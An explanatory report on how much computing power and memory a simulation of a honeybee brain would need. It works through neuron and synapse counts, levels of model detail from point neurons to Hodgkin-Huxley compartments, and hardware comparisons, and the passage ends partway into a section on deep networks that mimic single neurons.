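# Can today's computers simulate a bee brain? Compute budgets for neurons and for molecules

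## The bee brain, and what simulating it could mean

Estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a honeybee's brain range from a single computer chip to more than all the computers on Earth combined. This range comes mostly from disagreement about how much of the brain's physical detail a simulation has to contain, and much less from disagreement about the bee or the chips.

The honeybee is a good test case because it has a tiny brain but complex behaviour. AI researchers have also used it as a point of comparison. Eleni Shor, for example, compared the computation in a bee's brain with that of machine-learning models that classify images about as well as bees do.

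### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that keeps a small voltage across its outer membrane. Signals from other neurons raise or lower that voltage, and when it rises past a threshold, most neurons fire a spike, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond that travels down the cell's output fibre. The fibre connects to other neurons at junctions called synapses. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical that crosses a very narrow gap and changes the voltage of the receiving cell. Synapses vary widely in how strongly they affect that voltage, and many change in strength with use, which is a large part of how animals learn. Brains also contain other cells, called glia, that support the neurons.

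Most of a bee's neurons are in the optic lobes and the mushroom bodies. The optic lobes, behind the eyes, hold about half the cells in a worker's brain. The mushroom bodies, a pair of structures that combine smell, sight, taste and touch, hold another 40 percent, about 170,000 cells on each side, compared with about 2,500 in a fruit fly. The antennal lobes, which receive smell signals, are smaller, but much of what researchers know about learning in bees comes from studying them.

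### How firm the numbers are

A honeybee brain is usually said to have a million neurons. *Number of neurons in brain*, an entry in Harvard's BioNumbers database, traces this figure to a 2001 review by Randolf Menzel and Martin Giurfa, which gave around 960,000 neurons in about one cubic millimetre. Both have since rounded the number up. Menzel's *The honeybee as a model for understanding the basis of cognition* (2012) gives "1 million or so", and Giurfa's *Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains* (2025) gives "roughly one million".

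The classic count is lower and is based on very few bees. Witthöft (1967), in *Absolute Anzahl und Verteilung der Zellen im Hirn der Honigbiene*, cut a worker's brain into sections six thousandths of a millimetre thick, traced the cell nuclei of one half onto paper at 1,120-fold magnification, counted them and doubled the result. That gave 851,458 cells. Witthöft put the error at 15 percent either way, mostly because a nucleus cut through the middle appears in two sections. The doubling seems safe, because in the one part that Witthöft counted on both sides, the totals differed by less than 2 percent. Glia made up a little over 5 percent of the cells, which leaves about 810,000 neurons, the number that *Arthropod spatial cognition* gives for a worker.

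A newer method avoids slicing. Stolte (2021), in *'Bug Brain Soup' Expands Menu for Scientists Studying Animal Brains*, describes how R. Keating Godfrey, Wulfila Gronenberg and colleagues at the University of Arizona blended whole insect brains into a liquid to free the nuclei from the cells, then counted the nuclei. Their paper, as quoted by the forum user albertcardona, reports about 613,000 cells for the honeybee, with a standard deviation of 128,000. This is again a count of all cells, so the number of neurons must be somewhat smaller. The gap between 613,000 and 851,000 is real but not alarming, because a brain one standard deviation above the new average would fall within Witthöft's margin of error.

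Cell counts also depend on the species and sex of the bee. Barrett and Godfrey (2026), in *Sex‐ and Male‐Morph‐Specific Variation in Brain Mass and Cell Number Scaling*, used the same method on a solitary desert bee, *Centris pallida*, and found an average of 1.44 million cells in females and 0.89 million in males. These differences matter little for a computing budget, because the highest honeybee figure is about 1.6 times the lowest, while estimates of the computing power required differ by many powers of ten.

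The figure of a billion synapses is less reliable. Reference lists give it alongside the 960,000 neurons, but the sentence from Menzel and Giurfa in the BioNumbers entry covers only neurons and volume. Direct counts exist for small parts of the brain. In *Analysis of Structural Plasticity in the Honey Bee Brain*, Brown, Napper and Mercer used an electron microscope to estimate the synapses in a single glomerulus, one of the roughly 165 knots of tissue in each antennal lobe. The fruit fly's fully mapped brain allows a rough check. It has about 140,000 neurons and somewhat over 50 million synapses, or just under 400 per neuron. At that ratio, a honeybee would have between 240 and 375 million synapses. A billion is therefore probably a round number, and it could be several times too high. Since the work in a simple simulation grows with the number of synapses, such an error would make the task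 look harder than it is.

The brain's volume and mass are better established. Giurfa puts the volume at less than one cubic millimetre, and Popular Science's *Honeybees understand basic math* puts the mass at less than one milligram. The two figures agree, because brain tissue is about as dense as water and a cubic millimetre of water weighs a milligram. Brain size varies between bees, as *Natural variability in bee brain size and symmetry revealed by micro-CT imaging* found from X-ray scans, and tissue can shrink when a laboratory prepares it. Published volumes are therefore reliable to one significant digit, which is enough to estimate how many atoms the brain contains.

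### Simulation and emulation

In everyday speech, simulating a brain can mean either imitating what it does or reproducing how it does it. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report that shaped much of the later discussion, calls the first simulation, which mimics a system's outward results, and the second emulation, which mimics its internal causal dynamics "at some suitable level of description".

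They also give a stricter version. Let a system have a state x that changes by a rule f, depending on its input I, and produces an output O by another rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model with its own state X and rules F and G simulates the system if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the system if, in addition, F is the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states, so that the outputs match because the model works the same way internally rather than because G was chosen to fit them.

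Taken literally, the definition is too strict for any brain. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even a three-neuron circuit can behave chaotically, so that the smallest initial difference between the model and the original grows until they behave differently. They propose a weaker standard, in which the model's errors must be smaller than the noise already present in the brain, so that the model behaves in a way the original could have. Under this standard, an emulated bee could turn left at a different moment from the real bee and still count as an emulation.

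Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, keep the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. They add that "emulation" describes the kind of model and that its accuracy has to be measured separately, because a model can copy the brain's causal structure neuron by neuron and still copy it badly.

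### The ladder of detail

"At some suitable level" is where the trouble starts, because a brain has many levels. From coarse to fine, the main candidates are these:

- A network model describes the average activity of groups of neurons, and how the groups excite or inhibit each other, without representing single spikes.
- A point-neuron model gives every neuron one voltage and a firing threshold, ignores the cell's shape, and passes spikes along a list of synapses.
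- A compartmental model divides each neuron into many connected pieces, each with its own voltage and its own ion channels (the pores in the membrane through which charged atoms flow).
- A chemical model also tracks the reactions inside the cells and at the synapses, usually as concentrations of molecules that react and diffuse.
- Molecular dynamics computes the motion of every atom, in steps of about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second.

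Sandberg and Bostrom draw an analogy with computer emulators. A program that emulates an old machine reproduces its processor, its memory and the way these handle stored bits, but ignores the underlying electronics. Simulating the electronics too would be possible but wasteful. They allow that the right level of detail depends on the purpose and can differ between parts of one system. To reproduce an analogue video effect, for example, the emulator may have to model the circuits. A bee simulation could also mix levels, treating most neurons as points and adding detail where it turns out to matter.

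Nobody yet knows which level of detail is enough. Zanichelli and colleagues list glia, hormones, direct electrical contacts between some neurons, and the diffusion of signalling molecules among the things a simulation might need, and they call the matter "a strictly empirical question".

### Measuring the hardware

Computing power is measured in FLOP/s, the number of FLOPs a machine does per second. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. A simulation runs in real time if one second of brain activity takes one second to compute, but many simulations are slower. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 run at Fudan University in China that simulated 86 billion very simple neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 GPUs. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does thousands of calculations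 at the same time. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real time, so five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours to compute.

This report uses three machines for comparison. The RTX 5090 is a desktop graphics card that Nvidia released in 2025, the B200 is an Nvidia data-centre chip from the same generation, and El Capitan is a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The figures for the two GPUs are Nvidia's peak ratings, rounded, and El Capitan's is its measured speed on the standard supercomputing benchmark in November 2025.

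| Machine | FLOP/s, 64-bit | FLOP/s, 32-bit | FLOP/s, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 1.6 × 10¹² | 1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| B200 | 4 × 10¹³ | 8 × 10¹³ | 9 × 10¹⁵ |
| El Capitan | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | – | – |

The number of bits in the table is the precision with which the machine stores each number, and less precise arithmetic is faster. The B200 is more than 200 times faster at 4 bits than at 64, but only for multiplying large tables of numbers. Artificial neural networks need this operation, but a simulation of spiking neurons may not be able to use it. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the desktop card is slightly faster than the data-centre chip. Comparing a brain model's FLOP/s with a chip's FLOP/s therefore means little unless both are at the same precision, and the headline figure for an AI chip is usually the wrong one to use.

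A chip with more than enough peak FLOP/s can still run a brain simulation slower than real time. According to Schons, these simulations spend most of their time moving data in and out of memory, while the arithmetic units sit idle.

### Three meanings of "within reach"

Saying that today's computers can simulate a bee brain could mean any of three things: that the hardware is fast enough, that somebody knows what to run on it, or that the result would behave like a bee. People switch between these meanings, and whether the claim is true can depend on which one they use.

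There is still no really good model of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, even though Schons estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple model neurons. Modellers lack the data to set the strength of each synapse and the response of each cell. They need recordings from living animals, and the best so far cover about half of the worm's neurons, for a few minutes, while the animal is held still. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise report that a single GPU can already run a network the size of an insect's nervous system, but that the models remain "severely data-constrained".

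Giurfa describes a honeybee neuron, VUMmx1, that responds to sugar and branches into the antennal lobes, the mushroom bodies and the lateral horn. When an experimenter presented an odour and then stimulated this neuron instead of giving sugar, the bee learned to expect food from the odour. When the stimulation came before the odour, the bee learned nothing. VUMmx1 is the only neuron so far known to carry the sugar reward in this way, and it is still unknown how the bee's taste cells connect to it. A simulation with a million neurons might run at full speed and still fail to learn which odours signal food if the wiring around this one neuron were wrong.

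Whether a simulation resembles a bee has to be tested separately, and Zanichelli and colleagues complain that the field has no agreed tests. They want models tested not only on predicting neural activity but also on controlling a body and responding to the kinds of deliberate disturbance that experimenters inflict on real animals. One demanding candidate from research on bees is negative patterning, in which an animal gets a reward for stimulus A and for stimulus B but none when the two come together, so it cannot succeed by adding up what it has learned about each. Giurfa reports that honeybees master this task and that they need their mushroom bodies for such problems. A simulated bee brain should also pass the test, and should fail it with its mushroom bodies switched off.

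## The case that today's hardware is enough

The argument for modest hardware starts from the fact that a neuron affects the rest of the brain only through the signals it sends out, which for most neurons are spikes. Processes inside the cell can therefore influence behaviour only by changing when the cell fires or what its spikes do at the synapses. A model neuron that fires at the same moments as the real one when given the same input can replace it in the network, whatever else the model leaves out. A simulation then only has to add up the effects of spikes at synapses and determine when each neuron fires.

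Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, worked out this argument for the human brain after consulting more than 30 experts, and called it the mechanistic method. He asked how much computing power would be enough to perform the tasks that the brain performs. This is less demanding than emulation, because a model's spikes could differ somewhat from the brain's as long as its behaviour was right.

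### Why spikes might be enough

Some of the evidence comes from small invertebrate circuits. About 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and their relatives produce the rhythms that drive the stomach muscles, and models with a single voltage per neuron reproduce these rhythms well. Prinz and colleagues (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-neuron model of this circuit and found that very different synapse strengths and cell properties could produce much the same rhythm. If bee circuits tolerate as much variation, a modeller does not have to get every value exactly right. But Eve Marder, a specialist on the stomach circuit, told Carlsmith that the real circuit also moves smoothly between different modes of operation, which most models cannot do.

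Researchers have also tested whether simple models predict the spikes of single cells. Brette and Gerstner (2005) used a point neuron to predict the spikes of a much more detailed model, and correctly predicted 96 percent of them to within two milliseconds. Predictions for real cells are less accurate. In a review that Carlsmith cites, a point neuron with a moving threshold predicted about 60 percent of the spikes in one type of cortical neuron and 82 percent in another. Some of the misses are unavoidable, since a real neuron does not fire identically each time it receives the same input. The larger problem is that the experimenters injected current straight into the cell body, which bypasses whatever processing happens in the branches where synapses normally sit.

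Brains also use slower signals, including hormones and other molecules that drift between cells. Carlsmith accepts that these matter for behaviour, but doubts that they add much to the computation required. They tend to act over seconds, affect whole groups of cells at once, and occur less often than spikes. In one part of the mammalian brain, for example, a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release a single packet of a hormone. A simulation has to include such signals if the animal depends on them, but it can update them rarely.

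### The formula, worked for a bee

With those assumptions, the computing power needed is:

FLOP/s = (synapses × events per second × FLOP per event) + (neurons × FLOP/s per neuron)

An event here is one spike arriving at one synapse. In a forum post under the username guicost, Eleni Shor applied this formula to a honeybee, using round numbers of a billion synapses and a million neurons. She took the other values from Carlsmith's ranges for human neurons.

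| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events per synapse per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| FLOP per event | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| **All synapses, FLOP/s** | 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁹ | 10¹¹ |
| FLOP/s per neuron | 10² | 10⁴ | 10⁶ |
| **All neurons, FLOP/s** | 10⁸ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹² |
| **Total, FLOP/s** | 2 × 10⁸ | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹² |

Each central value is the geometric mean of its range, which is the square root of the product of the low and high values. For the event rate, this is the square root of 0.1 × 1, or about 0.3. The geometric mean is a sensible midpoint for a range that covers several powers of ten, because it is above the low value by the same factor as it is below the high one. An ordinary average of 10² and 10⁶ would be about 500,000, which is half the high value but 5,000 times the low one.

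The neurons take more computation than the synapses, even though there are a thousand times as many synapses. This is because the simulation updates every neuron at each time step, typically a thousand times a second, whether or not anything has happened to it, whereas the average synapse receives a spike only about once every three seconds and needs no computation in between. The uncertainty in the synapse count therefore hardly matters here. With 300 million synapses instead of a billion, the central total falls only from 1.3 × 10¹⁰ to 1.1 × 10¹⁰.

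The RTX 5090 desktop card has a peak of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. The central estimate of the computing power needed is less than 1/7,000 of that, and the high estimate is about 1 percent. The card is slow at 64-bit arithmetic, but even there the high estimate is about 70 percent of its peak. The El Capitan supercomputer has more than a million times the computing power of the high estimate.

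Shor left out learning, meaning the changes that experience makes to synapses, which Carlsmith budgets separately. A simulation that could not learn would be a poor model of a bee. Carlsmith estimates that learning takes from less than 1 to 100 FLOP per event. Including it at most doubles the synaptic part of the high estimate, which raises the total from 1.1 × 10¹² to 1.2 × 10¹². That total covers only running a finished model. Zanichelli and colleagues, who use a similar method based on counts of neurons and synapses, warn that fitting a model to experimental data beforehand can also take a lot of computation.

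### Where the ranges come from

Carlsmith settled on an average rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second per neuron, based mainly on energy use. Electrodes in living brains usually record between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second, but they may favour active cells because neurons that rarely fire are easy to miss. Lennie (2003) calculated from the energy supply of the human cortex that its neurons can average only about 0.16 spikes per second. When he deliberately underestimated the energy each spike uses, the figure rose to 0.94. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

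Carlsmith's low figure for a synaptic event is one FLOP, because in the simplest model a spike just adds a number, the synapse's strength, to the voltage of the receiving cell. In reality the effect rises and fades over some milliseconds. Sarpeshkar (2010) budgeted 40 FLOP for this, though Carlsmith is not sure exactly what Sarpeshkar had in mind. Carlsmith rounded up to 100 to leave room for things he might have missed.

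Carlsmith used three existing models to estimate the compute needed per neuron. The least demanding is the artificial neuron common in machine learning, which needs about one operation per step, or 100 FLOP/s at 100 steps per second. The second is a spiking model by Eugene Izhikevich, which imitates many of the firing patterns of real neurons and needs 13 FLOP per millisecond, or roughly 10⁴ FLOP/s. The third is the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which computes the currents through several kinds of ion channel and needs 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10⁶ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks this last model is more than the task requires, at least in the version that treats the whole cell as one compartment.

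The longest usable time step is less certain than these figures imply. Carlsmith cites work by Hansel and colleagues (1998) in which networks of simple neurons needed steps as short as a thousandth of a millisecond to synchronise correctly, at least with the standard methods of calculation. Other modellers build working networks with steps of a millisecond. Simulating a bee's million neurons with the shortest steps would take a million steps per second at about 10 FLOP per neuron per step, or 10¹³ FLOP/s. That is ten times the high estimate for neurons in the table, but still a tenth of the desktop card's peak.

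Carlsmith was only moderately confident in his estimates. He thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and put the probability that it would take more than 10²¹ at less than 10 percent. He is a philosopher by training, and he warns that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low numbers. They also disagreed about whether point neurons, or something like them, capture what a neuron contributes. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador thought they do, while Stephen Larson, who works on a simulated roundworm, thought this unlikely.

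A bee has about one neuron for every 100,000 in a human brain, so scaling Carlsmith's two thresholds down by that factor gives 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The first is close to Shor's central figure. The second is the peak of a hundred desktop cards, or a little over half a percent of El Capitan. This scaling is crude, but it probably overestimates what a bee needs, because human neurons tend to have more synapses than bee neurons. So if Carlsmith's judgement about humans is roughly right, a bee is unlikely to need more than a small part of one existing supercomputer.

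In *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, Collins (2018) reached 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for a honeybee with a simpler calculation. He multiplied a million neurons by 1,000 synapses each and 10 spikes per second, and counted one FLOP per synaptic event. His estimate agrees with Shor's partly by luck, because his firing rate is about 30 times her central one, but he counts a tenth as many FLOP per event and omits the computation that decides when neurons fire. Combining his firing rate with Shor's 10 FLOP per event would give 10¹¹ FLOP/s, which is still a thousandth of the desktop card's peak. Collins considers this level of calculation too simple to be realistic, and his preferred estimate, which uses detailed neurons, is about a million times higher.

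### Do bee neurons behave like human ones?

Shor's estimate uses human values for bee neurons, which is its weakest step. Shor is "very uncertain" whether this is reasonable, and mentions evidence that small animals perceive faster changes than large ones do, which could mean that their neurons fire more often. Lennie's energy argument concerns the human cortex, so it does not support using human values for bees.

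Recordings from insects show both very quiet and very busy neurons. The quiet ones are the Kenyon cells, which make up most of the mushroom bodies and so a third or more of a bee's neurons. *Feedback inhibition and its control in an insect olfactory circuit* reports recordings from 147 Kenyon cells in locusts. The cells averaged 0.09 spikes per second at rest and about 0.15 while the animal smelled an odour, although a few responded far more strongly, including one that fired about seven times during a one-second puff. Bees seem to be similar. *Insect Bio-inspired Neural Network Provides New Evidence* reports that in the part of the mushroom body that receives smell signals, only about 5 percent of Kenyon cells are active. The average firing rates of Kenyon cells are therefore at or near the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

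The cells on either side of the Kenyon cells are much busier. *In-situ recording of ionic currents in projection neurons and Kenyon cells* (Kropf and Rössler, 2018) describes how some 900 projection neurons carry smell signals out of a honeybee's antennal lobe at relatively high firing rates. The mushroom body's output neurons can also be busy. *Mushroom Body Extrinsic Neurons in Walking Bumblebees Correlate With Behavioral States* covers 19 such units in five bumblebees. The first unit listed fired about 26 times a second while the bee walked on level ground, which is about 26 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

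But there are few of these busy cells. *Ensemble Response in Mushroom Body Output Neurons of the Honey Bee* gives about 800 projection neurons and 400 output neurons for each mushroom body, against some 170,000 Kenyon cells. If all 2,400 projection and output neurons on both sides fired 26 times a second, they would raise the average for the whole brain by only 0.06 spikes per second. Their share of synaptic events, which the formula counts, is probably larger than their share of spikes, because each projection neuron connects to a great many Kenyon cells.

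These recordings do not cover the optic lobes, which make up about half the brain, but we can still bound the resulting error. If every neuron in the bee's brain fired 26 times a second, the synapses would need 2.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s at 10 FLOP per event, or 2.6 × 10¹² at 100. The second figure is under 3 percent of the desktop card's peak, so Shor's central estimate could be badly wrong about firing rates without changing the conclusion about hardware.

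Simulating when a bee neuron fires also appears to take an ordinary amount of computation. *Antennal Lobe Dynamics And The Generation Of Diverse Response Patterns* presents a honeybee model in which each projection neuron has one voltage, a leak, and four currents that push the voltage up or down. Each step takes about 20 FLOP, so steps of 0.1 milliseconds require 200,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which is well above Shor's central value but within the range. This is evidence of what modellers find useful, but real bee neurons may do something more complicated.

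Some neurons are harder to simulate because they do not rely on spikes. Carlsmith notes that certain cells in early sensory systems and in invertebrates release their chemical signals continuously, in amounts that depend on their voltage. Their synapses have no separate events to count, so the simulation has to recompute each synapse's effect at every time step. Today's hardware can handle the extra arithmetic, but the load on memory is much heavier.

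### Storage and memory traffic

Carlsmith budgets only for arithmetic and assumes that the computer has enough memory and can access it fast enough, which is not always true. In one very large simulation, Izhikevich could not store all the synapse strengths because they would have taken up 10,000 terabytes, so he had to regenerate the network's anatomy at every step.

A bee brain is much easier to store. For each synapse, the computer must store which neuron it connects to and the strength of the connection. Twenty bits are enough to number a million neurons, which leaves 12 bits of a four-byte word for the strength. That should be plenty, since most of the estimates Carlsmith collected put the information stored at a synapse at about five bits or less. A more generous layout uses four bytes for each of the two numbers. Depending on the layout, a billion synapses take up 4 to 8 gigabytes.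 The desktop card has 32 gigabytes of memory and the B200 about 180, so either can hold the network. The neurons add only about 20 megabytes, at five numbers each.

Complicated learning rules need more computer memory. Some theorists think a synapse needs several internal variables that change at different speeds to keep new memories from overwriting old ones. In an experiment Carlsmith describes, Kaplanis and colleagues (2018) gave each synapse in an artificial network 30 extra variables. Doing the same for a bee would add 120 gigabytes, which is too much for the desktop card but fits on a single B200.

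The memory bandwidth a simulation needs depends on how the program handles synapses. The efficient method is to read a synapse only when a spike arrives there. At Shor's central rate, this means reading 300 million synapses per second, or 2.4 gigabytes per second at eight bytes each. Nvidia rates the desktop card's memory at about 1,800 gigabytes per second, so the simulation would use about 0.1 percent of it. At Collins's 10 spikes per second, the traffic rises to 80 gigabytes per second, which is still less than 5 percent of the card's bandwidth.

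The alternative is to update every synapse every millisecond, which makes 10¹² updates per second. With one multiplication and one addition per update, that takes 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or 2 percent of the card's peak. But the card would have to read 4 to 8 terabytes per second from memory, which delivers only 1.8. Each second of bee brain activity would take at least two to four and a half seconds to compute, with most of the arithmetic units idle. A B200, whose memory delivers about 8 terabytes per second, could just about keep up if it didn't also have to write many changed values back. With the lower synapse count suggested by the fruit fly, 240 to 375 million, the traffic would be 1 to 3 terabytes per second, and the desktop card might keep up too.

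Programmers can usually avoid updating every synapse at every time step. If a synapse's effect fades predictably after a spike, the program can calculate how much remains from the time elapsed. Carlsmith cites a large simulation by Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2009) that updated its neurons every millisecond but its synapses only when spikes arrived. This shortcut does not work for synapses that release their signals continuously. If half of a bee's synapses were like this, they alone would produce 2 to 4 terabytes of traffic per second.

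The worst case at this level of detail assumes updates every millisecond and Carlsmith's high figure of 100 FLOP per update. That requires 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the full rated speed of the desktop card, so a real simulation would need several chips. Dividing the work between them should not take much bandwidth, because each chip can keep its own synapses and send the others only its neurons' output. Even if all million neurons sent a four-byte number every millisecond, the total would be 4 gigabytes per second.

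## The case for more detail inside each neuron

A point neuron adds up its inputs as though they all arrived at the same place. Real neurons receive most of their inputs on dendrites, which are branches with their own ion channels. Two spikes that arrive close together on one branch can have a larger effect than they would on separate branches, and a model without branches cannot reproduce this difference. Critics therefore argue that a simulation built from point neurons would leave out some of the brain's computation, even if its wiring were perfect.

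Collins takes this view of insects. He proposes compartmental models with additions for learning, glia and chemical signals. He does not think the simulation has to follow individual molecules.

### What the simplest model leaves out

In *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (2004), Izhikevich listed 20 things that real neurons do in response to simple pulses of current, and checked which of the common models could reproduce them. Some neurons fire in bursts, some fire more slowly the longer an input lasts, and some fire just after another cell stops inhibiting them. The threshold for firing also changes, so an input that was too weak a moment ago may now trigger a spike.

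The integrate-and-fire model can do very few of these things, because it has only one variable and a fixed threshold. Izhikevich called it "one of the worst models to use in simulations" unless the aim is to prove something mathematically. He was recommending his own model, which adds a second variable and can produce all 20 behaviours with the right settings. His model is still a point neuron, so much of what the integrate-and-fire model lacks can be restored with little extra computation and without modelling the cell's shape. The effects of branches are harder to restore, and models of branches usually start from the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952.

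### The Hodgkin-Huxley equations

Hodgkin and Huxley worked on the giant axon of the squid, an output fibre thick enough to put wires into. Their main equation describes how the voltage V across a patch of membrane changes, given the currents that flow through it:

C dV/dt = I − gₖn⁴(V − Eₖ) − gₙₐm³h(V − Eₙₐ) − gₗ(V − Eₗ)

On the left, C is the membrane's capacitance, the charge needed to change its voltage by a given amount, and dV/dt is the rate at which the voltage changes. On the right, I is the current coming in from elsewhere, such as a synapse or an electrode. The other three terms are the currents through potassium channels, sodium channels and a constant leak.

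These three terms have the same form. Each g is a conductance, which measures how easily current flows when all the channels of that kind are open. Each E is the voltage at which the flow stops, because the electrical pull on the ions (charged atoms) balances their tendency to spread to where they are scarcer. In the squid axon, Eₙₐ is 120 millivolts above the resting voltage and Eₖ is 12 millivolts below it, so opening sodium channels raises the voltage and opening potassium channels lowers it.

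The letters n, m and h stand for gates inside the channels, and each is the probability that a gate of that type is open. A potassium channel has four n gates and conducts only if all four are open, which gives n⁴. A sodium channel has three m gates, which open when the voltage rises, and one h gate, which closes. Each type of gate has its own equation. For n it is:

dn/dt = αₙ(V)(1 − n) − βₙ(V)n

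The first term is the rate at which closed gates open, and the second is the rate at which open gates close. Both α and β depend on the voltage. The equations for m and h have the same form but different rates.

The original values given in *Dynamical Systems in Neuroscience* (Izhikevich, 2007) can be used to work out what happens during a spike. At rest, about 1 percent of the potassium channels are open and only about one sodium channel in 11,000. When an input raises the voltage, the m gates respond within a fraction of a millisecond. Sodium flows in and raises the voltage further, which opens more sodium channels, so the voltage shoots up. The h and n gates respond more slowly. The h gates then shut off the sodium and the n gates let potassium out, and the voltage falls to slightly below its resting level. For a few milliseconds, while these gates recover, the cell cannot fire again or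 needs a stronger input to do so.

The integrate-and-fire model replaces this whole sequence with a rule that the voltage resets once it reaches the threshold.

### Joining the compartments

The equations above describe a patch of membrane that has the same voltage everywhere. To include the shape of a neuron, a modeller cuts it into short pieces, gives each piece its own set of equations, and lets current flow between neighbours. If compartment 1 is the cell body and compartment 2 is a dendrite, then:

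C₁ dV₁/dt = −I₁ + g₁(V₂ − V₁)

C₂ dV₂/dt = −I₂ + g₂(V₁ − V₂)

I₁ and I₂ are the total currents through each compartment's channels. The last term in each equation is the current from the neighbouring compartment, which is proportional to the voltage difference between the two. When the dendrite's voltage is higher than the cell body's, current flows into the cell body and raises its voltage. The constants g₁ and g₂ depend on the relative sizes of the compartments.

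Modellers can join hundreds or thousands of compartments in this way. Each can have a different mix of channels, so a branch can produce its own spike, which travels to the cell body or dies out on the way. The links between compartments add only a few FLOP per step, so computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of compartments.

### The cost per neuron

Izhikevich counted the operations needed to simulate one millisecond of each model's activity. Multiplying by a thousand gives the FLOP/s for one neuron, and multiplying that by a million gives the total for a bee's neurons, excluding synapses.

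| Model | FLOP per simulated millisecond | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for a million neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 5 | 5 × 10³ | 5 × 10⁹ |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1.3 × 10⁴ | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 1,200 | 1.2 × 10⁶ | 1.2 × 10¹² |

The Hodgkin-Huxley model requires a lot of computation for two reasons. Its α and β functions contain exponentials, which Izhikevich counted as ten operations each, and it has to trace the shape of every spike, which takes steps of about 0.1 milliseconds. The other two models can use steps of one millisecond. In 2004 Izhikevich thought a computer could run only tens of connected Hodgkin-Huxley neurons in real time. The peak arithmetic rate of an RTX 5090 would now be enough for about 80 million.

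Later work disputes his ranking. *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models* (Skocik and Long, 2014) found that the Izhikevich and Hodgkin-Huxley models take about the same amount of computation when each uses time steps short enough to give accurate results. *On the accuracy and computational cost of spiking neuron implementation* (Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero, 2020) found the Hodgkin-Huxley model to be the more efficient of the two, and concluded that FLOP counts are a poor guide to how long a simulation takes. The dispute matters little for a bee. Even if accurate Hodgkin-Huxley neurons needed steps ten times shorter than Izhikevich assumed, a million of them would take 1.2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, or 12 percent of the desktop card's peak.

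### Collins's estimate for a bee

Collins estimated that a honeybee brain made of compartmental neurons would need 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. He multiplied his simpler estimate of 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, based on one FLOP for each spike at a synapse, by Izhikevich's figure of 1.2 × 10⁶ FLOP/s for a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron.

This multiplies two figures in FLOP per second, so the result is not in FLOP per second. The calculation only makes sense if 10¹⁰ is read as the number of spikes arriving at synapses each second, and then it counts a full second of simulating a neuron for every spike. Each neuron in Collins's bee has 1,000 synapses that each receive 10 spikes per second, so he counts the computation for each neuron 10,000 times.

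Multiplying the compute per neuron by the number of neurons gives 1.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s. The synapses add another 10¹⁰, or less than 1 percent. But Collins also made an error that lowered his estimate: he took Izhikevich's figure for a single-compartment neuron to cover a neuron with many compartments. With 1,000 compartments per neuron, the total is 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a tenth of his estimate, which would require 10,000 compartments per neuron.

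| | FLOP/s | RTX 5090 (32-bit) | B200 (32-bit) | El Capitan (64-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One compartment per neuron | 1.2 × 10¹² | 1.2% of one card | 1.5% of one chip | 0.00007% |
| 1,000 compartments per neuron | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 12 cards | 15 chips | 0.07% |
| Collins's estimate | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 120 cards | 150 chips | 0.7% |

Collins concluded that existing supercomputers were fast enough, and the correction strengthens that conclusion. Numerical precision matters more here than for point neurons on a single card. If the thousand-compartment version needed 64-bit arithmetic, it would take 30 B200s, or 750 desktop cards.

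Memory could again be a tighter limit than arithmetic. A billion compartments with four variables each (V, n, m and h), at four bytes per variable, take up 16 gigabytes. Reading and rewriting them all every 0.1 milliseconds would move 320 terabytes per second, about as much as 180 desktop cards can handle. If a spike takes at least a millisecond to affect the next cell, a program could load one neuron, compute ten steps, and only then write the result back. That would cut the traffic to 32 terabytes per second, or about 18 cards. The run of a mouse cortex on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, discussed later, is a better guide to real speeds than these peak figures.

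### Copying one neuron with a deep network

A neuron's output might be predictable with far less computation than a compartmental model needs to reproduce its parts. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) tested this on a detailed compartmental model of a pyramidal cell, a large type of neuron in the mammalian cortex. They fed random patterns of spikes to the model's synapses, then trained artificial neural networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the voltage at the cell body and whether the cell would fire.

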